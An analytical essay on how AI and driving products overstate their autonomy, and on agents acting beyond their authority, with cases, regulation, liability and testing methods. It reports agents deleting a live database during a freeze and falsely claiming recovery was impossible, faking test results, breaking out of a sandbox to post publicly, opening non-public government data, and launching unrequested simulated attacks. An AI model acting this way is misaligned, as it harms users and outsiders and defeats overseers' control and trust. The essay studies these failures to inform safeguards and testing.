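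In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility for a bystander's death in a Model S crash. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) puts the award at about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

This verdict does not prove that the name "Autopilot" led to a death. The jury concluded that Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make the driver inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, but "design and rollout" covers much more than a name. In the appeal, the victims' side argues both that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026).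 A jury that accepted only the second argument could have reached the same result. Tesla blames McGee's recklessness and was still asking the court in November to set the verdict aside, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports Tesla's appeal to reverse the verdict (*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*). The attorneys general of three states want the court either to reverse the verdict or to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The cut would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million.

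A third case shows how hard it can be to connect a claim to a purchase. Tesla customers in California sued over statements that their cars could fully drive themselves, and a lower court let them sue as a group. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out that order, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that nobody had proved that all the customers saw the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. Thousands of buyers may have formed their beliefs about the cars in different ways. The ruling doesn't mean that the statement was true.

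### Automation that people were doing by hand

In the Tesla cases, the user had to do work that the name suggested the machine would do. A vendor can also hide that work by giving it to its own staff.

Nate promised that its shopping app would fill in the checkout page at any online shop. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases, with people needed only in unusual cases. According to the prosecutors, the software automated effectively none of the purchases, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed them by hand. These claims are accusations in an indictment, not findings like the California DMV's.

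If the allegations are right, investors would have a bigger complaint than shoppers, who may have received exactly what they ordered. Suppose a purchase costs $1 when a person completes it and almost nothing when software does. A company that automates 95% of a million purchases spends about $50,000 on labour, while one that automates none spends $1 million, and its costs keep rising with its sales. Shoppers would still have a real complaint about privacy, because a worker who completes a purchase by hand has to see what they are buying and where they live, and they thought they were giving that information only to a machine.

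Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at restaurant drive-throughs. In a January 2025 order, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto had claimed its product eliminated the need for people to take orders, when the vast majority of customers' orders needed human intervention. It also found that Presto had failed to disclose that another company owned the technology it used at first. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine. No court tested the evidence, so the findings are stronger than an allegation but weaker than a contested judgment.

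When remote workers help run a product sold as autonomous, its declared, configured and actual autonomy are hard to compare because the customer sees only her own side. A restaurant manager who watches the ordering system for a week sees no employee taking orders and reasonably concludes that it works alone. The restaurant did get a product that mostly ran without its staff, but the advertised claim that the technology was autonomous was false. Buyers need to ask whether a vendor means that the product runs without the customer's staff or without any human help, since a service that depends on remote workers can become slower when those workers are busy and more expensive when their wages rise.

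### Agents that would replace staff

Air AI promised small businesses something closer to an autonomous agent. In a complaint filed in August 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Air AI advertised conversational AI that could replace human sales representatives. The FTC also alleged that the company misled customers about what the technology could do, how much they would earn, and the company's refund guarantees. Some customers lost as much as $250,000, according to the complaint.

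These were allegations when the FTC made them, and only some of them concern autonomy. A false refund guarantee would be unlawful for any product, but the claim about replacing staff can increase a customer's losses. The shop's manager loses the price of the sales agent even if she keeps her salespeople. If she believes the advertisement and dismisses them first, she also loses the sales they would have made and has to hire again.

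The industry calls a milder version of this practice *agent washing*. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, uses the term for rebranding existing products, such as chatbots and assistants, as agents without giving them substantial ability to act. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell such agents actually did. That estimate depends on how one defines an agent. A broad definition would include a program that looks up an order before drafting a reply.

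Agent washing doesn't require a false sentence. A vendor can rename "Reply Suggestions" as "Reply Agent" and explain accurately, further down the page, that it is a suggestion engine that drafts emails for approval. A buyer who sees only the name may expect to come back on Monday to 100 answered emails, but instead find 100 drafts waiting for her approval.

### One name for several functions

A vendor can create false expectations by giving different products the same name, even if each product is useful. In June 2025, the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for US advertising, reviewed Microsoft's claims about Copilot, including the claim that it worked "seamlessly" across a customer's data. Microsoft used the name for both the Copilot inside programs such as Word and Excel and a chat product called Business Chat. The reviewers found that Business Chat couldn't create documents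 the way Copilot could inside the Office programs, so a user might have to take extra steps by hand. They also found that people wouldn't necessarily understand the difference because the products shared a name, and recommended that Microsoft disclose the limits.

The reviewers also questioned a productivity claim. Microsoft had reported that up to 75% of users said Copilot made them more productive, which the reviewers considered evidence of how people felt, not of how much they produced. Microsoft disagreed with some of the conclusions but said it would follow the recommendations. The reviewing body cannot issue fines, and it made no finding that Microsoft broke the law.

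A user who learns what "Copilot" does in Word can reasonably expect it to do the same in another window. Experience is usually the best remedy for a misleading advertisement, but it becomes unreliable when different products share a name. A user who learns the name from a harmless product may also expect too little of an agent that can do much more. Agents that exceed their authority are a separate problem, but a shared name can make that problem harder to foresee.

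### Three ways to restrict a name

Governments have gone furthest in regulating names for driving systems. California, the United Kingdom and China each use a different method.

| | What the rule restricts | How to tell whether a name breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's Vehicle Code, since 2023 | Names and marketing for partial automation that imply the car is autonomous | Ask what a reasonable person would believe |
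| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Listed terms, unless the authorities have approved the vehicle as self-driving, and marketing likely to confuse people about this | Check the list and the approval, then ask about confusion |
| Instructions from China's industry ministry, April 2025 | Terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance | Check the wording |

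California's rule covers any misleading name, including future ones, but companies and regulators can argue for years about what a reasonable person would believe. The DMV's Tesla case raised the same kind of question, although it concerned advertising that began before the 2023 rule took effect. Tesla dropped "Autopilot" in California almost five years after the first advertisements in the case.

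The UK's list is more predictable because a manufacturer may use a protected term for a vehicle only after officials approve that vehicle as able to drive itself safely. The Act left the list to later regulations, on which the government consulted in 2025. The Act also makes confusing marketing a separate offence, so a company can't get around the law just by choosing a word that isn't on the list.

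Reuters reported China's restrictions a few weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car with driver assistance. A ban on words is quick to apply and easy to check, but a company can easily get around it by picking a new word that suggests the same thing, unless the authorities also prescribe the replacement.

### Would protected terms suit AI agents?

A legally protected term would help buyers most if it referred to something they couldn't check themselves. A shop manager, for example, can't inspect a vendor's servers to find out whether software or people in another country are answering her customers. If the law limited which products could be called "autonomous agents", she would know that two advertisements using the term meant the same thing by it.

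But the UK's method needs an approved category, and AI agents don't have one because the scales for them disagree on the highest level. Regulators could impose one scale. They would then have to decide how to treat Codex, which might qualify for the protected term with full access and no approval prompts but not in read-only mode. Car names raise a similar problem when one vehicle has several features, but a user can change an agent's type several times in an afternoon.

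Even a good name might not keep people's beliefs accurate. DriveAssist was a modest name, and the drivers' training stressed the system's limits, but after half an hour of uneventful driving most of them wrongly trusted it to slow down for a tight curve. A law requiring every vendor to call its product an "assistant" probably wouldn't keep users' beliefs accurate either. Teoh concludes about cars that a system's name can mislead people but can't teach them how to use the system.

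Regulating specific claims would be more useful than regulating general labels. A vendor that advertises "no human involvement" should have to disclose how often its own staff step in, and one that advertises a replacement for salespeople should have evidence that customers have managed without salespeople. The US actions over Presto and Air AI suggest that existing law covers such false claims, at least after investors or customers have lost money. A disclosure rule would help earlier, because buyers could see the figure before paying.

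The product should also state the user's role at the point where she starts the work, for example "this agent pays refunds under $50 without asking you". Singer and Jenness's experiment suggests this may help. After clear instructions, 88 of 90 drivers understood their role under either name. In IIHS's survey, people had only the name, and almost half thought they could let go of the wheel with Autopilot. The two studies used different drivers and different questions, so the comparison is rough. Such a statement also has an advantage over a name, because the vendor can change it when the setting changes.

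The sentence should include the most important thing the system doesn't do. For the refund agent, that might be "it does not check whether the photograph matches the order". Marketing departments will dislike this. Users may also forget the limitation after a few hundred uneventful refunds, as drivers forgot limitations they had never encountered. The agent could therefore repeat it beside the payments where it matters, such as unusually large ones.

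## When agents do more than they declared

*Overreach* means acting with more autonomy than the vendor declared or the user authorized. A warning beside a payment, for example, is useful only if the agent waits for someone to read it. While an oversold refund agent leaves the clerk with 100 drafts to send on Monday, one that overreaches takes actions she never asked for, which may affect people who have never heard of the product.

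The best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 have four causes: the user states a limit but no permission enforces it, the agent has wider access than its task needs, the agent misjudges which actions need approval, and the agent gives a false report that keeps the user from noticing or repairing the damage. Most of the cases involve more than one of these.

| Case | Where it happened | What it affected |
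| --- | --- | --- |
| Replit's agent deletes a customer's database, July 2025 | A commercial product in ordinary use | Live business records, later recovered |
| An OpenAI model opens non-public Medicare data, June 2026 | An evaluation of an unreleased model | A real government website |
| An OpenAI model posts to public GitHub, disclosed July 2026 | An internal evaluation | A real public website |
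| Claude attempts three risky actions at Anthropic, disclosed August 2026 | Internal use | Nothing, because an automated check stopped them |

The user was an outside customer only in the Replit case. But the OpenAI cases were less contained than the word "evaluation" suggests, since the websites were real and the Australian government hadn't agreed to take part.

### A freeze that existed only in words

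In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. He was *vibe coding*, which means describing software in ordinary language and letting an AI write it. Replit called itself "The safest place for vibe coding", according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Lemkin liked the service enough to spend $607.70 in three and a half days, on top of his $25 monthly plan.

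Lemkin had ordered a freeze, telling the agent to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. His company, SaaStr, says he gave eleven warnings in capital letters against changing the code. The Register's report seems to connect those warnings with a different problem, invented records, so it isn't certain what each warning was about. The agent's later messages acknowledged the freeze, so the freeze itself is not in doubt.

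The agent could nevertheless write directly to the company's production database, which holds an app's live data. At the time, Replit apps used one database for both testing and live data. Lemkin's team hadn't known this, and SaaStr partly accepts the blame for assuming the databases were separate.

During the freeze, the agent got empty results from some database queries and then ran commands that deleted the live data. The deleted records covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. When Lemkin asked, the agent confirmed that it had deleted the database without permission. It also told him that he couldn't get the data back, because Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases and the agent had destroyed every earlier version.

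Lemkin tried the rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces. He went back to using the agent, tried another freeze on 20 July, and reported that the agent broke it within seconds.

His freeze failed because it was only an instruction to the model. The database still accepted the agent's commands because the agent's account had permission to send them. Repeating the warning eleven times did not make it enforceable. Warnings may also become less effective as a session goes on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, though training them for this helped.

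Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly on 20 July that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He said Replit had begun to separate test and live databases automatically. He also promised to give the agent access to Replit's documentation and to build a mode in which it could plan but not change anything. Replit (2025) announced the documentation access on 1 August, along with a screen that distinguished the two databases more clearly. Replit's *September 5, 2025* (2025), a page of release notes, lists the Plan mode. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would amount to a real code freeze.

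Separating the databases is the important change because permissions now restrict the agent where only instructions did before. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent can't modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. The agent should therefore no longer be able to delete a production database, as it did to Lemkin's, even if it ignores all its user's instructions.

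The agent can still change the live data indirectly, through publishing. If it deletes a column of phone numbers from the test database, publishing the app deletes that column from the live one too. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy, and waits for her approval. Renaming a column can also lose data, because Replit drops the data unless the user confirms that she meant a rename. A permission now protects the live data while the app is being built, but during publishing that protection depends on an approval prompt, and people who have approved many harmless prompts tend to stop reading them.

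### Access wider than the task

Lemkin's agent didn't need write access to live records to build an app. Without it, he would have lost only some test data when the agent misread a few empty query results. Removing access an agent doesn't need is usually the easiest way to protect against overreach, and it limits the damage whatever the model's reason for acting.

Access is harder to limit when an agent can browse the web. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model opened non-public statistics on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The model was searching for answers during an evaluation by OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI says the model accessed no personal health records or sensitive data. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI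 has confirmed its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated". If opening the files took little skill, the portal was poorly protected, and Kwon advised Australian organizations to invest more in website safeguards. But weak protection doesn't authorize an agent to open files. A search task authorizes it to read what a website offers to the public, but this agent's access extended to whatever it could open.

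OpenAI could have prevented the breach by confining the model to a list of approved websites, but this would have made the model much less useful for research, because the best source is often one that nobody thought to list. A looser rule would let the agent read any public page but require it to stop at anything that requires credentials or is clearly not meant for visitors. The agent would have to recognize such pages, so this rule would still depend on the model's judgement.

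An agent can also give someone else more access than the user requested. In one incident that Anthropic describes from its own offices, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check compared the role with the request and blocked the action.

Nothing would have broken that day, but harm would have come later if the new administrator had deleted something by mistake or a thief had stolen her password. A clerk who asks the shop's assistant to let the accountant see the refund totals would probably be pleased when the accountant can see them, and would have no reason to check what else the accountant can now do.

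### Actions that needed approval

An autonomous agent is supposed to handle routine steps alone and consult its user about consequential ones, so it must be able to tell them apart. The clearest case of an agent misjudging this comes from an OpenAI evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

The model found a significant improvement. It had been instructed to post the results only to Slack, the workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's rules, under which participants submit their results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A sandbox was supposed to block the model from outside websites. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted the results publicly.

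The two instructions conflicted, but the one from the people running the evaluation had more authority. The other was part of the material the model was working with, like a customer's email to the refund assistant. A careful employee who noticed the conflict would have asked about it. Even one who misread the instruction would presumably have asked after finding that the company had blocked the website.

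OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one produced by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in another company's test. The leak arguably did the public some good because the training method was useful, but a customer list leaked the same way would have been a disaster.

OpenAI's earlier models attempted less because they stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction. OpenAI attributes the new behaviour to persistence, which also lets the model work on hard problems for days. This is awkward for designers of autonomous agents, because Feng and colleagues' L5 agent is meant to find a way round obstacles without help, and a paywall, a broken link and a security restriction can all look like obstacles.

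The other two incidents inside Anthropic are similar, except that the automated check intervened in time. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next. In the other, during a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 *pods*, which are small groups of programs running on shared servers. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

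These three incidents show that Claude still attempts such actions and that a second model can catch them, but they don't show how often Claude attempts them. Anthropic chose the incidents to support a change of default, and a list of successful blocks can't include actions that nobody noticed.

Checks on single actions can also miss a violation spread across several actions. Suppose the shop's payment software rejects any refund above $50, and an agent settles a $400 claim with eight refunds of $50. Each refund is within the limit, but the total is eight times what the manager meant to allow. OpenAI found something similar when a model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been set. The individual steps could look acceptable, but nobody would have approved the result.

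OpenAI paused internal access to the model after such incidents and added a monitor that examines the whole session and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it rated the ones they missed as low severity. One missed action was an attempt to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a shared machine. It failed only because the command timed out, so the low rating partly reflects luck. OpenAI has since restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first several weeks.

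### False reports

An agent that oversteps does more damage when it is also the user's main source of information. Before the deletion, Lemkin complained that Replit's agent was hiding bugs with fake data and reports, and misreporting the result of a *unit test*, a small automatic check on one part of a program. In a video, he also described a database with 4,000 records of fictional people. A developer who relies on a passed test will move on to the next feature, so every false result adds to the work she has to redo later.

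The agent's statement about the rollback was false in a different way. The agent admitted to the deletion when asked, but this statement hid the fact that the data could be restored. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have lost the data permanently.

SaaStr calls this deception and says the agent tried to conceal the deletion. Masad attributed it to the agent lacking access to the right internal documents, which did have the answer. The Stack quotes Replit's description of a rollback, which included database changes. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its response or not known about the recovery options. Ignorance seems the likelier explanation for what the agent said about the rollback, though it hardly explains the fake test results. Either way, a user can't tell a lie from a confident mistake by reading the agent's response.

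The agent's explanation of its motives deserves even less weight. When Lemkin pressed it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100. News reports repeated this as a confession. But a language model questioned angrily about a disaster tends to produce the kind of apology people write after disasters, whatever led to the command. The database log would be better evidence of what happened, though Lemkin may have had no good evidence of why the agent ran the command.

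An agent can also overreach while reporting truthfully. In OpenAI's case of the private solutions, the model got past a security check and disclosed this to the user in its comments and written reasoning. A user who reads the comments can stop the session. But the model kept going, so a user who comes back the next morning gets an accurate account of something she would have forbidden. Developers therefore have to test separately whether an agent stays within scope and whether it reports honestly.

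### How often models leave their scope

Individual cases show that overreach happens but not how common it is. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a rate for one severe kind. In a simulation, it counted the runs in which a model completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its scope. The attacks went through the *supply chain*, which means that they reached their victims by way of software the victims trusted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). (The second figure has no connection with the 6.3% of flagged, manually approved Claude Code sessions that contained serious unrequested harm.)

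If runs are independent, a model with a rate of 29.2% has a 97% chance of at least one such attack in ten runs of that simulation (1 − 0.708^10 ≈ 0.97). At a rate of 6.3%, the chance is about 48%. Neither number applies to ordinary requests, such as help with a spreadsheet. The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the separate programs that block hacking, so the test measured the model's behavior without an important part of the product's protection.

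The two models are also hard to compare because a run counted only if the model completed the attack, which takes skill as well as willingness. GPT-5.6 Sol might have attempted as many attacks as Astra and failed at more of them, in which case Astra would be more capable but no more inclined to leave its scope. The distinction hardly matters to a potential victim, but a developer needs to know whether skill or inclination explains the difference, because more training on hacking tasks would raise the rate of completed attacks even if the inclination stayed the same.

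OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests of scope and honesty, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is stronger evidence of concern than a statement of principle, because delaying a flagship model costs money. But OpenAI designed the tests and decided what counted as reliable, and another company with the same results might have released the model.

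### Who pays for the damage

When an agent does something nobody authorized, the loss can fall on its vendor, the business that uses it, or an outsider. The best-known ruling on AI systems that deal with customers concerns an outsider. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduced fare after buying a ticket, which was not the airline's policy.

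In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information and that another page of its website gave the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. By the same reasoning, if the shop's assistant promises a refund for the cracked kettle, the shop can't tell the customer that he shouldn't have believed it.

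The ruling is from a small tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It concerned a statement rather than an action, and it left open what Air Canada could recover from whoever supplied the software. Between a business and its vendor, the contract usually matters most. In its terms of use from December 2024, for example, OpenAI told users to evaluate the system's output before using or sharing it, with human review as appropriate, and capped its own liability at the greater of $100 or a year's fees.

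A contract that makes the user responsible for reviewing output suits a suggestion engine. A clerk reads and corrects the draft before sending it, so she has a fair chance to catch mistakes. An autonomous agent that pays refunds has already paid them before she sees anything. Under the same contract, she is still responsible for supervising the agent, even though it was bought to work without supervision.

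There is still a reasonable case for leaving much of the loss with the user. She knows what is at stake, whereas the vendor can't tell a hobby project from a company's only customer records. She can keep backups, withhold passwords and choose a stricter mode. If vendors had to cover every loss, they would probably restrict their agents heavily or raise prices, and careful customers would be worse off because of careless ones.

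That case is weakest when the vendor could have prevented the loss far more cheaply than its customers could. Suppose 1,000 businesses use a coding agent, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $20,000 because the agent deletes live data. Their expected losses total $200,000 a year. The vendor could prevent nearly all of them by separating test data from live data, at a cost of $50,000 a year. Protecting themselves would cost the businesses $300 each, or $300,000 in total, and none would do it because each expects to lose only $200. Yet if the contract leaves the losses with the customers, the vendor saves $50,000 a year by doing nothing, at least until customers start to leave.

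These numbers are invented, but Lemkin's case has the same structure. Replit began rolling out the separation over a weekend, but Lemkin had no setting that would have enforced his freeze. Masad promised him a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. This was decent of him, but a refund covers only the price of the tool. It would not have paid for more than 100 hours of work or for the data if the rollback had failed.

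Responsibility is harder to assign when a product lets users supervise an agent but discourages them from doing so. A vendor might set an agent to run without prompts by default, train it to ask fewer questions, advertise how long it can work alone, and still make the user responsible for watching it. In Anthropic's own experiment, paid testers approved more than 86% of dangerous commands. A vendor with evidence like that can't reasonably treat the user's approval as its main safeguard. Anthropic responded sensibly by moving the check from the user to a model. When a vendor's model does the checking, the vendor should arguably bear some of the loss from that model's mistakes.

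A simple version of that rule, in which the vendor pays only for mistakes by its own check, would penalize the safer design. Suppose a company's developers encounter 20 dangerous commands in a month, each of which would cost $5,000 if it ran. At the catch rates in Anthropic's experiment, manual prompts would let about 17 through, costing $85,000, while the automated check would let through about 2, costing $10,000. The vendor would owe $10,000 with the automated check and nothing with the prompts, so it would have an incentive to bring back the prompts and let users click through them.

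The division of the loss should therefore depend on whether the user had a realistic chance to prevent it, not on who formally approved the action. A developer who deliberately turns off every check on a machine full of customer data had that chance and should bear most of the loss. She should also bear most of the loss from a refund that she approved after a clear prompt showed her the wrong amount. If the agent breaks a limit that the product appeared to let her set, as happened with Lemkin's freeze, the vendor should pay. The vendor should also bear more of the loss than the user when she approves the hundredth unreadable prompt of the day, because the vendor chose to ask that often.

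Outsiders need a simpler rule because they had no say in the agent's settings. Whoever deployed the agent should answer to them first and settle with the vendor afterwards, as the airline had to answer to Moffatt. In the Medicare case, OpenAI both built and ran the agent, so nobody else shares the blame. The Australian government is considering whether the breach broke the law.

Any such rule depends on the injured party finding out. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a publicly available address. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays and worries in Canberra. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The company has since informed more than 100 organizations worldwide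 about incidents involving its agents. Unless the law requires such reports, victims learn of the damage only if the company that may have to pay for it tells them. Australia is considering a law that would require them, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

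## How a declared level can be tested

The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach from an email sent by the company responsible. A shop that buys a refund agent would rather find out whether the agent overreaches before it handles any money. The shop should also find out whether the agent is oversold, meaning that it needs more help than its label says. The most detailed proposal for testing autonomy detects overselling better than overreach.

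### Measuring how much help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation*, in which a user stands by to help and the tester looks for the least help the agent needs to reach a chosen success rate. An ordinary benchmark instead counts how many tasks the agent completes alone. The standby user can be a person or another AI agent, and records every contribution.

Suppose the shop's manager wants the agent to handle at least 80% of 100 test emails correctly.

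1. In the first round, nobody helps. The agent handles 55 emails correctly. If it had reached 80, it would have been at L5.
2. In the second round, a clerk does only what an L4 user would do, such as approving or rejecting an action. The agent handles 70 correctly.
3. In the third round, the clerk also gives advice, as an L3 user would. She might explain whether the shop counts a hairline crack as damage. The agent handles 84 correctly and passes.
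4. The manager reads the clerk's record. It shows that she gave approvals and advice but never took over the work, so the agent is at L3.

An L1 agent would need five rounds. To save time, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects. A manager who guessed L3 would start with the third round, see the agent pass, and then try the second. The agent's 70% in that round would confirm L3, so the test would take only two rounds.

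The level depends heavily on the required success rate, as the same three results show.

| Success rate the manager requires | Level |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | L5 |
| 65% | L4 |
| 80% | L3 |
| 90% | L2 or lower |

A vendor could therefore call this agent L5 or L3 by choosing a different threshold, so a buyer needs to see the threshold next to the level. The result also depends on the number of emails tested. With only 100, a score of 84% is compatible with a true rate of about 76% to 90%, so another batch might put the agent at L2. The helper affects the result too, because an experienced clerk gives better advice than a new one, and an AI stand-in may give advice unlike either.

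### What the level leaves out

An assisted evaluation measures how much help an agent needs, but a declared level is a promise about what the agent won't do alone. In the third round, the agent could have paid ten refunds without asking the clerk. The evaluation would count all ten as successes if they were correct, but if the vendor had sold the agent as a copilot, each one would have broken the promise the clerk relies on.

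Suppose a more capable agent never asks anyone anything and handles 90% of the emails correctly. It passes the first round and scores L5, even if it is labelled a "copilot". A buyer who compares the score with the label would at least notice the mismatch.

A mediocre agent that never consults the clerk is harder to detect. It scores about 55% in each of the first three rounds, because she can't approve or advise on anything it doesn't bring to her. It can pass only when she is allowed to take over its work, which puts it at L2 or lower. That level suggests close collaboration, but the agent would pay refunds without her approval as readily as the L5 agent.

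Feng and colleagues recognize that a level should set an upper limit, and they want developers to demonstrate that an agent behaves at a particular level "and no higher". Finding the minimum help an agent needs can't demonstrate this, so the tester also has to check whether the agent takes actions alone that it shouldn't.

### Testing for forbidden actions

A *conformance test* checks whether a product behaves as its specification says. To test a declared system type, the tester first lists the actions that type forbids without approval. For a suggestion engine, the list covers any change to the user's work or to anything outside it. A refund copilot must not pay a customer, send an email or delete a record until the clerk agrees. For an autonomous agent, the list covers everything outside its scope and the exceptions it should refer to the user, such as refunds above $50.

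The tester then creates occasions when the agent has some reason to do these things. Ordinary work doesn't supply enough of them. If one email in ten asks for more than $50, then 300 ordinary emails give the agent only 30 chances to exceed the limit. Awkward occasions are the most informative:

- A customer demands $400 today and threatens to post a bad review.
- The clerk doesn't answer a request for approval for six hours.
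- An email claims that the manager has already approved the refund.
- The agent could settle a $400 claim with eight refunds of $50.
- The clerk stated the limit 500 emails earlier in the same session.

Finally, the tester counts violations, with a separate count for attempts that other software blocked. If the agent tries to pay $400 and the payment system refuses, the shop loses nothing. But a shop without that safeguard would lose the money, so its manager needs to know about the attempt.

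IMDA, Singapore's information technology and media regulator, gives similar advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It recommends attempting disallowed actions before deployment to make sure the restrictions work. These tests show whether the restrictions hold, but not how often the agent would run into them.

An agent that does nothing would pass a conformance test, so the tester also needs to measure how well the agent does its job. An assisted evaluation can measure this.

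### What a clean result shows

Let *p* be the probability that the agent commits a violation on any one occasion. The chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, that is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. If the true rate were above 1%, a clean result would be even less likely. A tester who sees no violations in 300 trials can therefore put an upper limit of about 1% on the rate, at 95% confidence. A handy approximation for the limit is 3/*n*.

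| Independent trials without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate | Violations per 1,000 occasions at that limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

For a refund assistant, 300 clean trials are fairly reassuring. Ten unapproved payments of $400 in 1,000 occasions would cost the shop $4,000, and the true number may well be lower. The same result would be useless for an agent that can delete the company's only customer database. Showing that it does so less than once in 100,000 occasions would take about 300,000 clean trials, so it is far easier to remove its permission to delete the database.

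The trials must also be independent. If the tester writes 30 emails and runs each one ten times, the agent may respond the same way to every copy. The 300 runs then provide little more information than 30 would, and the limit is closer to 9.5% than to 1%.

A single score can hide which violations an agent committed. Lassiter and Bent describe a risk score by Rabanser and colleagues that multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. Suppose one agent mislabels an email in 5 of 100 tasks, and each mistake is a low-severity violation. Its score is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. Another agent mislabels an email in one of its 100 tasks and empties the shop's bank account in another. The average severity of these two violations is 0.625, so its score is 0.02 × 0.625, which is also 0.0125. A test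 report should therefore list the number of violations for each kind of action.

### When a clean result stops applying

The upper limit applies only to the agent, settings and kinds of occasion in the test. If the shop later gives its agent a tool for issuing gift vouchers, the earlier trials can't show whether the agent will ask before using it.

Testing every combination of settings requires many more trials. Codex has nine combinations of sandbox and approval handling, so 300 trials of each would come to 2,700, without counting custom rules. A vendor may also replace the model while keeping the product's name, or change what a permission mode allows, as Anthropic did with auto mode.

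A model might also behave differently when it is being tested. Invented customers and payments that never reach a bank could reveal the test to the model, which might then be more careful about asking for approval than it is at work. Running more trials with the same clues wouldn't solve this. A tester can make the test cases more realistic by placing them in the agent's ordinary queue, with payment disabled, and then compare the results with logs of real work. But the logs reveal only the violations that somebody recognizes.

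### Certificates

Few buyers can run thousands of trials, so most will depend on evidence from others. Feng and colleagues propose an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A third party, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would issue it.

To apply for a certificate, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, an argument, with evidence, that the agent doesn't exceed the level. The certifying body would run its own private evaluations, then either issue the certificate or ask the developer to improve the agent or the argument.

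Other developers, and even other agents, could read the certificate. This would help someone assembling a team of agents, because a team of only L1 agents would wait indefinitely for instructions.

A change to the agent's specifications or environment can invalidate the certificate. The developer would then have to reapply, though Feng and colleagues would allow a faster procedure for minor updates. This is a serious weakness for products that change every few weeks, because either the certificate is out of date most of the time or the certifying body has to treat many changes as minor without testing them. Renewal would be more practical if the certificate listed which changes require new tests.

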